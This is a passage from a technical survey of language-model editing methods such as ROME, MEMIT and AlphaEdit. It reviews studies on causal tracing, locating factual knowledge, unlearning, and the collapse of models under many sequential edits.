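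In all four models, the best single component beat the full model on average across eight tasks. In Llama 2 7B, one component classified film reviews with 91.7% accuracy, compared with 75.8% for the full model. This comparison is biased toward the components because the researchers used the test answers to pick the best of more than a thousand. However, the same component picked for film reviews also beat the full model on business reviews, by 94.9% to 84.7%.

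Other components were much worse than chance. The worst one for sorting news into four topics was right only 3% of the time, so it must carry information about the correct answer and lower that answer's score. Three of the five worst heads for film reviews attended mostly to the correct label in the examples and lowered its score, much like the copy-suppression heads behind some self-repair. Between 23% and 30% of all components each favored a single label whatever the input.

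The researchers used this variety to improve the models. Given 24 labeled examples, they put three or four in the prompt and used the rest to learn one weight for each component's direct contribution. They compared this with putting all 24 examples in the prompt, and with calibration, which learns only one weight for each possible answer. The table shows average accuracy over the eight tasks, in percent.

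| Model | Few examples | Best single component | 24 examples in prompt | Calibration | Reweighted components |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 61.2 | 66.6 | 63.8 | 67.7 | 69.8 |
| Llama 2 13B | 69.7 | 74.2 | 73.5 | 74.2 | 75.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 75.0 | 76.7 | 72.7 | 77.2 | 77.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.3 | 77.0 | 77.9 | 79.0 | 79.5 |

Reweighting scored highest in all four models, beating the long prompt by 1.6 to 6.0 points. But in three of them, calibration achieved most of that gain without using the model's internals. Reweighting beat calibration by 0.5 to 2.1 points, with the smallest margins in the two models that performed best to begin with.

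The components' roles also depended on the prompt's wording. When Chang and colleagues changed only the solved examples, the components' accuracies stayed similar, with an average correlation of 0.80. Between two randomly chosen prompt templates, the correlation was 0.34, and for two of the tasks the five best components hardly overlapped. Weights learned with one template may therefore help little with another, which is a serious limitation for an edit that has to work when the prompt is reworded.

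### Why these edits work better than many others

The main reason is that little or no computation follows the edit. Gandelsman, Basile, Chang and their colleagues changed only terms in the final sum. When Chang and colleagues pruned their best components from the running model, later components received different inputs and accuracy fell sharply. COAR does change the running model, but when Shah and colleagues used it to correct single mistakes, most of the filters they deleted were in the last few layers.

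This advantage has a practical drawback. Suppose an editor wants to remove only the direct contribution of a head four layers from the end. Setting the head's weights to zero would also remove its output from the input of the later layers, so the editor has to leave the weights as they are and add code that computes the head's contribution and subtracts it from the final sum. The code takes little computing time, but anyone who runs the model without it gets the old behavior back.

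The researchers also knew what they wanted to remove and had labeled examples of it. Waterbirds labels the background of every image, so it is easy to compare images with different backgrounds. To remove a habit such as insulting users, someone would first have to collect examples of insults in many contexts, along with otherwise similar harmless replies. Results on CounterAnimal show that deleting even a well-understood cue can be risky, because the same heads may be useful on other images.

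Finally, a classifier makes one choice from a short list, so an edit succeeds if the right option scores highest, even if the scores themselves are considerably off. A language model writing a paragraph makes hundreds of choices from a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, and each chosen token becomes part of the input for the next. Subtracting a contribution from the final sum can change the first token, and every component in the model then processes a different text. Chang and colleagues left text-generation tasks for future work.

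## Rewriting a single fact in a middle layer

Unlike a subtraction after the last layer, an edit to the weights of a middle layer needs no extra code, but it can change what every later layer computes. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced the best-known edit of this kind, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. ROME replaces one fact with another. They designed it to test a theory about where models store facts, so their work involves both finding the right components and editing them.

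### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues first looked for the internal states that matter when a model completes a factual statement. In "The Space Needle is in downtown", the subject is the Space Needle and the correct next word is Seattle. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and the researchers record its internal states.
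2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, which usually makes the model answer incorrectly.
3. In the restored run, they add the noise again but set the state at one token and one layer to its value from the clean run. The later layers then continue from there.

Suppose the probability of "Seattle" is 90% in the clean run, 10% in the corrupted run and 50% in the restored run. Restoring that one state recovers 40 of the 80 percentage points lost, so the state probably carries much of the information about the Space Needle.

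The researchers averaged such results over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention outputs. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction.

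"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" (Meng et al., 2022) concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the model add a subject's properties to the residual stream at the subject's last token, and that later attention heads copy the relevant property to the end of the prompt. The paper also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact.

### Treating an MLP matrix as a memory

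ROME changes *W*, the second matrix of an MLP layer, which turns the neurons' activations into the layer's output. Meng and colleagues treat *W* as a store of key-value pairs, where each key is a pattern of neuron activations and its value is the vector that *W* produces from it. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, they change *W* so that the Space Needle's key produces a different value.

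They find the key **k** by placing "Space Needle" after 50 short random texts and averaging the neurons' activations at the last token of the name. Then, keeping the weights fixed, they use gradient descent to find a new value **v** that makes the model complete the prompt with "Paris" when **v** replaces the layer's output at that token. They also penalize changes in the model's predictions after "Space Needle is a", so that the model still treats the Space Needle as the same kind of thing.

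Finally, they replace *W* with

*Ŵ* = *W* + (**v** − *W* **k**) (*C*⁻¹ **k**)ᵀ / (**k**ᵀ *C*⁻¹ **k**)

The matrix *C*, estimated from Wikipedia text, records how strongly the neurons are usually active, separately and together. Of all the matrices that map **k** exactly to **v**, *Ŵ* changes the outputs for the other stored keys the least, measured by squared error. The added term has rank one, so it responds to a single direction in the neurons' activations and always writes a multiple of the same vector.

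The formula also shows how far an edit spreads. For any other pattern of activations **x**, the edit adds *s* times the correction **v** − *W* **k**, where

*s* = (**k**ᵀ *C*⁻¹ **x**) / (**k**ᵀ *C*⁻¹ **k**)

Suppose the layer has two unrelated neurons, both with an activation of 1 for the Space Needle. In ordinary text, the first neuron's average squared activation is four times the second's. An input that sets only the first neuron to 1 then receives 20% of the correction, and one that sets only the second to 1 receives 80%. The edit relies mostly on the neuron that is less active in ordinary text, which limits the damage to other subjects.

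ROME avoids one of the main difficulties with self-repair, which is having to predict how later components will respond to an edit. The search for **v** runs the rest of the model at each step, so those components can respond during the search, and the method keeps adjusting **v** until the new answer is the most likely output. But the search covers only a few prompts, so the effect on other prompts still has to be measured.

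Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a data set they built from false statements to which models initially assign low probability. In 7,500 separate edits of GPT-2 XL, the new answer became more probable than the old one for nearly every original prompt and 96.4% of rewordings. For similar subjects whose correct answer was the old one, that answer was still more probable than the new one in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. Fine-tuning one layer instead reduced this figure to 40.4%. In the larger GPT-J, ROME succeeded on 99.1% of rewordings.

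By these measures, ROME edited single facts very well. But the edits work in only one direction. Editing the statement that the Space Needle is in Seattle does not change the model's answer when a user asks for Seattle's iconic landmark, so changing that answer requires a second edit.

### Does tracing a fact show where to edit it?

Meng and colleagues found that edits generalized best in middle layers, at the subject's last token, much as the average trace had suggested. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked whether traces also predict the best layer to edit for individual facts. If they do, and tracing points to layer 6 for one fact and layer 17 for another, an editor should presumably edit the two facts in different layers.

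They used 652 CounterFact facts that the 28-layer GPT-J already completed correctly. For each fact, they restored MLP outputs around a given layer, five layers at a time, and measured how much of the answer's lost probability returned. They then edited the fact with ROME at nine different layers and calculated a rewrite score, the increase in the new answer's probability as a share of the largest possible increase. For example, a rise from 2% to 51% scores 0.5.

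At layer 6, where editors usually apply ROME in GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was −0.13. Facts that seemed to be stored more strongly at layer 6 were therefore slightly harder to rewrite there. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in the rewrite score, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

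These percentages partly reflect how well ROME works. Its average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last, so within most layers there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues found the same lack of relationship when they scored edits on rewordings and similar subjects, used a second data set, and tested GPT-2 XL.

They also tried four variants of the editing task, meant to make it more like causal tracing. Their example prompt was "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", which the model completes with "Spain".

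| Task | Prompt | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Standard edit | Normal | Make "Sweden" more probable |
| Tracing reversal | Normal | Make the answer from the corrupted run more probable |
| Fact erasure | Normal | Make "Spain" less probable |
| Fact amplification | Normal | Make "Spain" more probable |
| Fact forcing | Noise added to the subject | Make "Spain" more probable |

They combined these tasks with four editing methods, including ordinary fine-tuning with a limit on how far each weight can change. On average, the choice of layer now explained only 58.5% of the variance, which left more for tracing to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. It helped most with fact forcing, the variant that most resembles causal tracing and has the least practical use. Even for fact forcing, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

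Causal tracing helped identify the subject's last token as a good place to edit, and it may correctly show where the model carries information about a fact. Hase and colleagues don't conclude that it is useless. But locating that information is a different problem from finding the best place to change the answer, and success at locating a component did not carry over to editing it.

### Outweighing a fact without removing it

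The residual stream is a sum, so an edit can work even in a layer where the model doesn't store the fact. The new vector only has to outweigh the old ones.

Suppose the MLP layers at the Space Needle's last token eventually give Seattle a lead of 4 logits over Paris. Layer 9 contributes 1 of these, layer 17 contributes 3, and layer 6 contributes none. An editor then changes layer 6 so that it favors Paris by 7. If the later layers' outputs stay the same, they still favor Seattle by 4, and Paris leads by 3. If their outputs change, the search for **v** can find a vector that works despite the change. Deleting the contribution of layer 17 instead, where the model mostly stores the fact, would leave Seattle ahead by 1.

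Hase and colleagues suggest the same explanation: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They find this surprising because rearranging a transformer's layers usually badly damages the model. ROME can work in many layers even if they aren't interchangeable, because it finds a new key and value for whichever layer it edits.

Because an edit can override the old fact by adding to the residual stream without erasing it, changing the answer is easy, but verifying that the fact is gone is hard. The old fact's presence may not matter to someone who only wants to correct an answer. It matters more if the aim is to remove dangerous knowledge, because a different prompt or later training might bring that knowledge back.

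### Directions that only matter after an intervention

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) propose a more specific mechanism. They studied interventions that set a component's activation along one direction to its value on another prompt. Such an intervention can change the model's answer even if the model doesn't normally use that direction to produce the answer.

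Their simplest example is a network that copies a number *x* to its output. It has three hidden units with the values (*x*, 0, *x*), and its output is 0 times the first, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third. Only the third unit carries *x* to the output. The first varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero.

We can also intervene on the direction that combines the first two units equally. With an input of 1, the hidden values are (1, 0, 1). If we set the amount in this direction to its value for an input of 5, they become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 0 + 4 + 1 = 5. The intervention uses the variation in the first unit to activate the second, creating a path that the network did not use before, but the output is the same as we would expect if the direction stored the input.

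MLP layers have plenty of room for such paths. In GPT-2 Small, *W* maps 3,072 neurons to a stream with 768 dimensions, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions of neuron activity don't affect the layer's output. On the task of choosing between two names, the researchers found a direction in one MLP layer that reduced the right name's lead by 46.7% on average, but replacing all the activations in that layer increased it by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that could not affect the output, the reduction fell to 13.5%. They also found an even more effective direction after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers.

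A ROME edit also detects one direction in the neurons' activations and writes one vector. Makelov and colleagues approximated each of a set of ROME edits in GPT-2 XL with an intervention along a single direction. In layers 20 to 35, the interventions closely matched the edits in how much they raised the new answer's probability and how much they changed the layer's other outputs. The interventions depended almost entirely on activity that normally has no effect on the layer's output, and without it their rewrite scores were below 0.001. The edited layer can therefore write the new answer in response to activity that identifies the subject but previously cancelled out.

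This explains how ROME could succeed in layers that did not store the original fact. But the close match was in layers 20 to 35, whereas Meng and colleagues found that edits generalized best at layer 18. The comparison also did not test rewordings. It therefore shows that a ROME edit can work this way, but not that all successful edits do.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue against calling such directions illusions. They show that the proposed test also rejects the direction that actually carries the signal in the three-unit network. Changing the third unit from 1 to 5 makes the output 5, but the output is only 1.8 when the test removes the part of that direction that cannot affect it. They also point out that the direction found in the name task changed the model's choice in only 4.2% of cases, which they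 regard as a failure to find relevant structure. They object that, in the experiment with facts, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair.

These are serious objections to the test, but they matter less for editing. Makelov and colleagues agree that an editor may legitimately create a new path, but they warn against treating a successful ROME edit as evidence that the model had stored the fact in the edited layer. Hase and colleagues' results support that warning, whatever one calls the directions.

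### Negated and true-or-false questions

If an edit only makes a subject trigger a new word, the model should produce that word even where it makes no sense. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*. In one example, the edit changes the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. A correctly edited model would complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", but would not do so if the prompt ended in "is not".

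ROME's design makes this difficult. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the edited layer writes the same vector at "Darrieux" whether "is" or "is not" follows. Only later components can account for the negation, and the search for **v** did not require them to.

The researchers tested nine recent methods, all derived from ROME, on Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They made 2,000 edits to each model from each of four data sets, in batches of 100. They also reversed the test by editing the models with negated statements. The table shows the percentage of cases in which Llama produced the edit's exact target word, with the range across the nine methods.

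| Data set | "Is" edit, "is" prompt | "Is" edit, "is not" prompt | "Is not" edit, "is" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-CounterFact | 96–98 | 67–77 | 76–86 |
| ZsRE | 94–96 | 83–89 | 82–92 |
| MQuAKE | 78–97 | 52–65 | 67–82 |
| Wiki-CounterFact | 65–78 | 4–8 | 34–56 |

A good editor should score high in the first column and low in the other two. On three of the data sets, the models usually produced the target word even when negation made it wrong. Edits succeeded less often in Qwen, but negation again made much less difference than it should have. With MEMIT, a popular method that spreads an edit over several layers, Qwen produced the target on 93% of ordinary Multi-CounterFact prompts and 72% of negated ones.

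Liu and colleagues say that all the methods collapsed on all four data sets. That is too strong for Wiki-CounterFact, where Llama rarely produced the target on negated prompts after an ordinary edit. Their tables also don't show how often the unedited models completed negated statements with facts they had learned in ordinary training. If the unedited models also produced those facts despite the "not", part of the problem would lie in the models rather than in the editing.

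In the other test, the researchers changed the form of the answer. They turned each edited fact into a statement, such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English", and asked the model to judge it true or false. On Multi-CounterFact, Llama answered "true" in 46% to 77% of the cases they counted, and Qwen in 27% to 37%. On MQuAKE, Llama's rate was only 16% to 34%. Qwen's was lower still with eight of the methods, at 12% to 17%, but reached 74% with the ninth, EMMET.

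These scores are somewhat too low because they exclude statements that a model judged true both before and after the edit, but include those that changed from true to false, which count as failures. The test also put a fact-checking instruction before the statement. This longer context could alter the subject's key and weaken the edit's effect, so some of the failures may come from a narrow key rather than from a lack of meaning.

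Liu and colleagues compare editing to adversarial attacks, in which tiny changes to a photograph make a model misclassify it. In both cases, a search for the smallest change that produces a given output need not find a meaningful one. Their results fit this explanation but don't rule out others, since they tested the models after 2,000 edits and never after just one. Even so, many edits got nearly perfect scores on the standard tests but failed when the question took a slightly different form.

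### Editing the lookup instead of the output

The strongest evidence that localization can help comes from *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024). The paper argues that methods such as causal tracing find components that strongly affect the output, but often miss those that supply the information. It divides factual recall into a lookup, in which MLP layers add a property to the residual stream at the subject's tokens, and an extraction, in which later components turn that property into an answer. If an edit changes only the extraction, the model can still retrieve the old property by another route.

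To find the lookup, they used facts about which of three sports an athlete plays. At each layer, they trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the correct sport from the model's internal state. They chose the MLP layers where probe accuracy rose quickly, since these seemed to be adding the sport to the stream. CounterFact has too many possible answers for this approach, so they first found the components that write the answer directly to the logits, then the MLP layers that affect the answer through those components.

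They made the edits by fine-tuning rather than with ROME. They trained only the selected components to give the new answers and to preserve other facts and performance on ordinary text. They compared the lookup layers with components chosen by causal tracing, randomly chosen components and the whole model. They kept the number of trainable parameters the same, except when they trained the whole model or all of its MLP layers. The results are averages over Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B.

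After editing facts about 16 or 64 athletes, the researchers tested the models on the same facts in a multiple-choice format not used in training. Models edited in the lookup layers chose the new sport more often than the other edited models, by a margin of more than 40%. The researchers also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. This recovered up to 63% of the supposedly forgotten facts after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup layers.

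Probes showed a similar difference inside the models. After edits guided by causal tracing, a probe could still read an athlete's original sport from the early layers with almost 100% accuracy. The edited models gave a new answer, but the old one remained in the residual stream, as we would expect from the Seattle and Paris example. Edits to the lookup layers removed much more of the old answer.

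The advantage did not appear in every task. When the researchers changed the sport of every basketball player to golf, or did the same for another sport, the choice of components made little difference. On CounterFact, edits to the lookup layers did better on rewordings and multiple-choice questions, but retraining recovered almost nothing with any method, so that test could not distinguish between the methods. The probes also required a small set of possible answers, and the researchers chose the layers by hand.

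### Different meanings of localization

Guo and colleagues present their results as a partial answer to Hase and colleagues, but the two groups mostly agree about causal tracing. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, edits guided by causal tracing were often no better than training the whole model. The two groups reach different conclusions about localization largely because they looked for different things.

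| Study | What it tried to locate | Unit of comparison | How it tested edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | States that restore a correct answer | Average over many facts | New answer, rewordings, similar subjects |
| Hase and colleagues | MLP outputs that restore a correct answer | Each fact separately | New answer, rewordings, similar subjects |
| Makelov and colleagues | Directions that change an answer | Pairs of facts and single edits | New answer |
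| Guo and colleagues | MLP layers that supply a property | Groups of facts | Other formats, retraining, probes |

Averaging traces over many facts helped researchers choose which type of component and which token to edit, but tracing an individual fact did not help them choose its layer. Finding the lookup stage for a group of facts made edits more robust, though mainly in tests that Hase and colleagues did not run. An editor who only wants a new answer to one prompt can choose from many layers, but one who wants to remove the old information has more reason to find where it enters the residual stream.

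Facts also suit this approach unusually well because the subject's name marks both the token where the lookup happens and the prompts on which the edit should act. A habit such as insulting users has no such name, so an editor would first have to find some other pattern of activations to serve as the key, one that is present whenever the model is about to produce an insult and absent otherwise.

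## Spreading an edit over several layers and making many edits

ROME changes one fact in one layer, but anyone maintaining a model would want to correct thousands of facts. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma et al., 2022) extended ROME to large batches of edits. Its method, MEMIT, spreads each edit over several MLP layers because earlier work suggested that edits are more robust when the weights change less.

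### Dividing a shift among layers

In GPT-J, MEMIT edits layers 3 to 8. For each fact, it first uses gradient descent to find a target state for the residual stream after layer 8, at the subject's last token, that makes the model give the new answer. Because the stream is a sum, any of the six layers can supply part of the change. MEMIT goes through them in order and assigns layer *l* the share

(target state − current state at layer *L*) / (*L* − *l* + 1)

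where *L* is the last edited layer. The denominator is the number of layers still to edit, including *l* itself.

Each layer has to write its shares for all the facts in the batch. If the columns of *K* are the facts' keys and the columns of *R* are their shares, the change to the layer's weights is

Δ = *R* *K*ᵀ (*C*₀ + *K* *K*ᵀ)⁻¹

Here *C*₀ is ROME's matrix *C* times a number that sets how strongly to protect existing outputs. ROME forces the new value exactly, whereas this formula balances storing the new value against preserving those outputs, so a layer may write somewhat less than its share.

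Suppose the required shift is 12 units and the editor divides it among layers 5 to 8. If the contributions add up, each layer writes 3. But later layers may oppose or amplify what earlier ones write. The table shows what happens if layer 8 receives half or twice what layers 5 to 7 write.

| What arrives at layer 8 | Total if every layer writes 3 | Shares if recalculated after each layer |
|---|---|---|
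| Exactly what was written | 12 | 3, 3, 3, 3 |
| Half | 7.5 | 3, 3.5, 4.4, 6.6 |
| Twice as much | 21 | 3, 2, 1, 0 |

Fixed shares would miss the target by 4.5 or 9 units. MEMIT avoids most of this error by running the model again after editing each layer and dividing only the remaining shift among the layers not yet edited. The total is then 12 in every row, provided the last layer writes its full share. But in the second row, layer 8 has to write more than twice its planned share, which defeats the purpose of spreading the edit. The correction also applies only to the state at layer 8. Attention heads at later tokens can read the altered stream after layer 5, 6 or 7, and the target does not account for the effects.

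MEMIT worked well on a single large batch. After 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, the new answer was more probable than the old one for 98.9% of the original prompts and 88.6% of rewordings. For similar subjects, the correct answer was still the more probable one in 73.7% of cases, down from 83.5% before editing. Results were almost as good in the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX. Applying ROME 10,000 times in a row gave about 50% on all three measures, which is also what a broken model would score, because each test compares only two answers.

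### What the division costs

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Residual Distribution in Locate-then-Edit Model Editing* that dividing the shift makes edits less accurate. For 200 facts, they gave one layer at a time its share of the full shift and left the other layers unchanged. In Llama 3 8B, GPT-J and GPT-2 XL, the last layer raised the new answer's probability by nearly the maximum possible. The other layers raised it by less than 70 percentage points, and the first by less than 10. When they instead searched for a separate vector for each layer, every layer raised the probability almost as much as the last.

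The decline would occur even if contributions added up perfectly. Suppose the new answer starts 6 logits behind the old one and the full shift gains it 12. With five layers, the formula gives the last layer the whole shift and the earlier ones, going backward, a half, a third, a quarter and a fifth of it. Applied alone, these shifts would give the new answer a probability of 99.8%, 50%, 12%, 5% and 3%. The test therefore shows that part of a shift has little effect by itself, and MEMIT does not rely on it having more.

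A second comparison is better evidence. The farther a layer was from the last one, the less its divided output resembled the output from a separate search. So the best vector to write at layer 4 is apparently not just a smaller copy of the best one at layer 8, although the amounts added account for part of the difference.

Li and colleagues also derived an upper limit on the error in a layer's weight change:

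error ≤ (‖*R*\* − *R*_L‖ + (*L* − *l*) ‖*R*_L‖) · ‖*Q*‖

*R*\* holds the shifts the layer should write, *R*_L holds the shifts wanted at the last layer, and *Q* depends on the keys. The limit grows with the distance *L* − *l* and with batch size. They conclude that it also grows with the number of earlier edits, but their argument is faulty. The earlier keys enter *Q* inside an inverse, so adding more of them would tend to lower the limit. The claim is supported only by their measurements, in which the error grew with both batch size and the number of edits.

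Their remedy, BLUE, edits only the first and last of the chosen layers and runs a separate search for each. Two layers are usually enough. When the researchers searched at every layer of Llama 3 in turn, the search took an average of 25 steps at the first layer, 11 at the second, and less than one at the third.

BLUE improved scores by an average of 35.59% across four editing methods and three models, but the gains varied widely. MEMIT improved by 130% in Llama 3, 17% in GPT-2 XL and 7% in GPT-J, while AlphaEdit, a newer method, never improved by more than 4%. The harm from dividing the shift evidently ranges from serious to very slight, depending on the model.

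### From gradual forgetting to collapse

Facts change continually, so an editor cannot always make all the changes in one batch. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, edited GPT-2 XL and GPT-J one fact at a time. With ROME, nearly every new edit succeeded at first, but the model slowly forgot earlier edits and its answers about similar subjects got worse. Then, after between 100 and 1,000 edits, it suddenly forgot most earlier edits and could no longer do simple language tasks such as judging film reviews. New edits also began to fail. With MEMIT, GPT-J lasted until about 1,400 edits, and before then it forgot roughly a third as many earlier edits as with ROME.

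The weights of the edited layers drifted steadily from their original values and jumped at the point of collapse. With ROME, a single fact could cause the jump. Some edits disabled the model even when made first, and these changed the weights about 400 times as much as normal edits on average. MEMIT did not have this problem with single facts. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar contrast from a short test on GPT-J, in which ROME had lost all earlier edits by the 25th, while MEMIT had lost none at any recorded point.

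Interference between edits to the same weights can explain the gradual phase, since each new edit also adds a small part of its correction to the outputs for earlier subjects. Suppose that part is 1%. After 1,000 edits in unrelated directions, the errors add up to about 32% of a full correction (√1,000 × 1%). If all the corrections point the same way, the errors add up to ten full corrections.

The norm of the edited matrices (the square root of the sum of their squared entries) also grows. *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing* (2025) reports this growth with all four types of editing method tested on GPT-2 XL. In *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025) made 10,000 edits to Llama 3 8B in batches of 100. The norm grew more than tenfold with MEMIT and about twofold with AlphaEdit.

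A short calculation shows why. In the simplest form of ROME, without the matrix *C*, an edit changes the output for the key **k** from **v**_old to **v**_new and leaves the output for any perpendicular input unchanged. It follows that

‖*W*_new‖² = ‖*W*_old‖² + (|**v**_new|² − |**v**_old|²) / |**k**|²

The norm therefore grows whenever the new value is longer than the old one. If each update raises the squared norm by 5%, the norm is about 11 times as large after 100 updates. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) finds such exponential growth. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, the norm grows linearly if a method ignores earlier edits, grows logarithmically if it penalizes disturbing them, and stays within a fixed limit if its updates are equivalent to one large batch. The two papers presumably make different assumptions about how long the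 new values become.

Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues argue that the growth helps new edits succeed but harms everything else, because the edited layers come to dominate the residual stream. Suppose the edited layers write a vector of length 3 and the rest of the model writes a perpendicular vector of length 4, so their sum has length 5. If the first vector becomes ten times as long, the sum has length of about 30. The final normalization then divides by about six times as much as before, so every other direct contribution shrinks to about a sixth of its size.

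### Wrong additivity or interference?

Comparing methods partly separates errors caused by poor division among layers from those caused by interference in shared weights. ROME edits only one layer, so it doesn't have to divide the shift, yet it collapsed first. MEMIT divides each shift among six layers of GPT-J. It worked with 10,000 edits in one batch but collapsed after about 1,400 edits made one at a time. The formula for a batch accounts for all the new keys together, whereas an edit made later can overwrite an earlier one. Interference is therefore the more likely cause of collapse in GPT-J.

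In Llama 3 the two errors seem to reinforce each other. After 3,000 edits in batches of 100, the model had lost almost all of its ability on six language tasks with ordinary MEMIT, but had kept most of it with MEMIT plus BLUE. Dividing the shift badly across layers may require larger weight changes, which disturb more of the information stored in the model. But BLUE also edits fewer layers, so the comparison does not show which difference mattered.

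*Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) attributes the accumulation of noise to additive updates, meaning additions to the weights rather than to the residual stream. It proposes multiplying the edited matrix by a rotation instead, which leaves the matrix's norm unchanged. This keeps the weights from growing but would not make later layers respond more predictably.

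### Editing where existing knowledge is not

To prevent interference, AlphaEdit (Fang, Jiang et al., 2024) restricts the edit to directions that existing knowledge does not use. Suppose the inputs we want to preserve activate only the first of two neurons, while the new fact's key activates both. Changing only what the second neuron writes gives the new fact a new output and leaves the outputs for the preserved inputs unchanged.

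For a real layer, let the columns of *K*₀ be the keys of a sample of preserved facts. AlphaEdit computes a projection matrix *P* for which *P* *K*₀ = 0 and adds Δ*P* to the weights instead of Δ. Then

(*W* + Δ*P*) *K*₀ = *W* *K*₀

so the layer's outputs for the sample do not change, however large Δ is. The search for Δ also penalizes disturbing earlier edits and penalizes the overall size of the update.

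Almost every direction has some activity in a sample as large as the 100,000 Wikipedia facts used here. AlphaEdit therefore treats a direction as unused if its activity falls below a threshold, which makes the guarantee approximate. The next table shows results, as percentages, after 2,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100. The BLUE figures come from Li and colleagues.

| Model | Method | New answer | Rewordings | Similar subjects |
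|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Unedited | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | MEMIT with BLUE | 99.6 | 94.1 | 83.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 |
| GPT-J | Unedited | 16.2 | 18.6 | 83.1 |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 98.6 | 95.5 | 63.6 |
| GPT-J | MEMIT with BLUE | 99.7 | 96.9 | 74.6 |
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 99.8 | 96.4 | 75.5 |

AlphaEdit greatly outperformed ordinary MEMIT in Llama 3, and the model edited with AlphaEdit kept its original scores on the same six language tasks through 3,000 edits. But its answers about similar subjects still got much worse, so preserving the sample does not preserve everything. MEMIT with BLUE, which uses no projection, did about as well as AlphaEdit, and did better on similar subjects in Llama 3.

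Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) question in *FisherEdit* whether the projection does much. In Llama 3 8B, only a few dozen directions exceeded AlphaEdit's threshold, so *P* left most updates nearly unchanged. Turning the projection off hardly affected the scores, while weakening the penalty on the update's size made them collapse. A stricter threshold protected similar subjects better but made edits fail more often, because the removed directions also carried information the edits needed. Fang and colleagues had found that adding the projection to three other methods improved their editing scores by 28% on average, so the projection may be more useful in methods without AlphaEdit's penalty.

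### How long the protection lasts

*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) confirmed the original success rates at 2,000 edits and then continued to 10,000. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the new answer was more probable than the old one.

| Model | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 99.8 | 48.3 | 97.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.3 | 49.0 | 69.4 |
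| GPT-2 XL | 99.5 | 49.2 | 48.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97.5 | 48.2 | 47.5 |

All four models were at chance level after 5,000 edits. GPT-J's recovery is odd because later edits should not restore earlier ones, and Suresh and Hariharan could not rule out a measurement error. The low score for Llama 3 8B at 10,000 edits is more certain because Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues independently measured 72.7%.

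General ability also declined over the 10,000 edits, with Llama 3 8B's score on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects, falling from about 0.6 to about 0.1. After about 5,000 edits, its score dropped sharply on a test of whether models refuse unsafe requests and answer harmless ones. None of the edits concerned safety, so a long series of factual corrections can change behavior that nobody meant to edit.

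AlphaEdit also failed in Gemma 2 2B, where its success rate was 45% after only 2,000 edits. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that it failed because it wrongly assumes additivity. Gemma 2 normalizes an MLP layer's output before adding it to the residual stream, so a change in the weights does not produce a proportional change in the stream. They did not test this explanation by removing the normalization. AlphaEdit worked in Qwen2.5 3B, where 99.8% of edits succeeded.

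Other remedies have worked for more edits in their developers' own tests. Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues stop the search as soon as the new answer is the most probable one, and they penalize growth in the norm. With both changes, models kept their general ability through 10,000 edits. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) describes a method that protects the directions in which a weight matrix acts most strongly, and reports tests on Llama 3 with up to 20,000 edits.

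### When the model has to write the answer

Most of these scores compare the probabilities of two given answers. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, instead tested whether edited models generate correct answers themselves. They collected 19,249 questions from three standard question-answering data sets and used six methods to correct a model's wrong answers, restoring the original model after each edit. In Llama 2 7B, the methods averaged 38.5% on this test, compared with about 96% under the usual evaluation.

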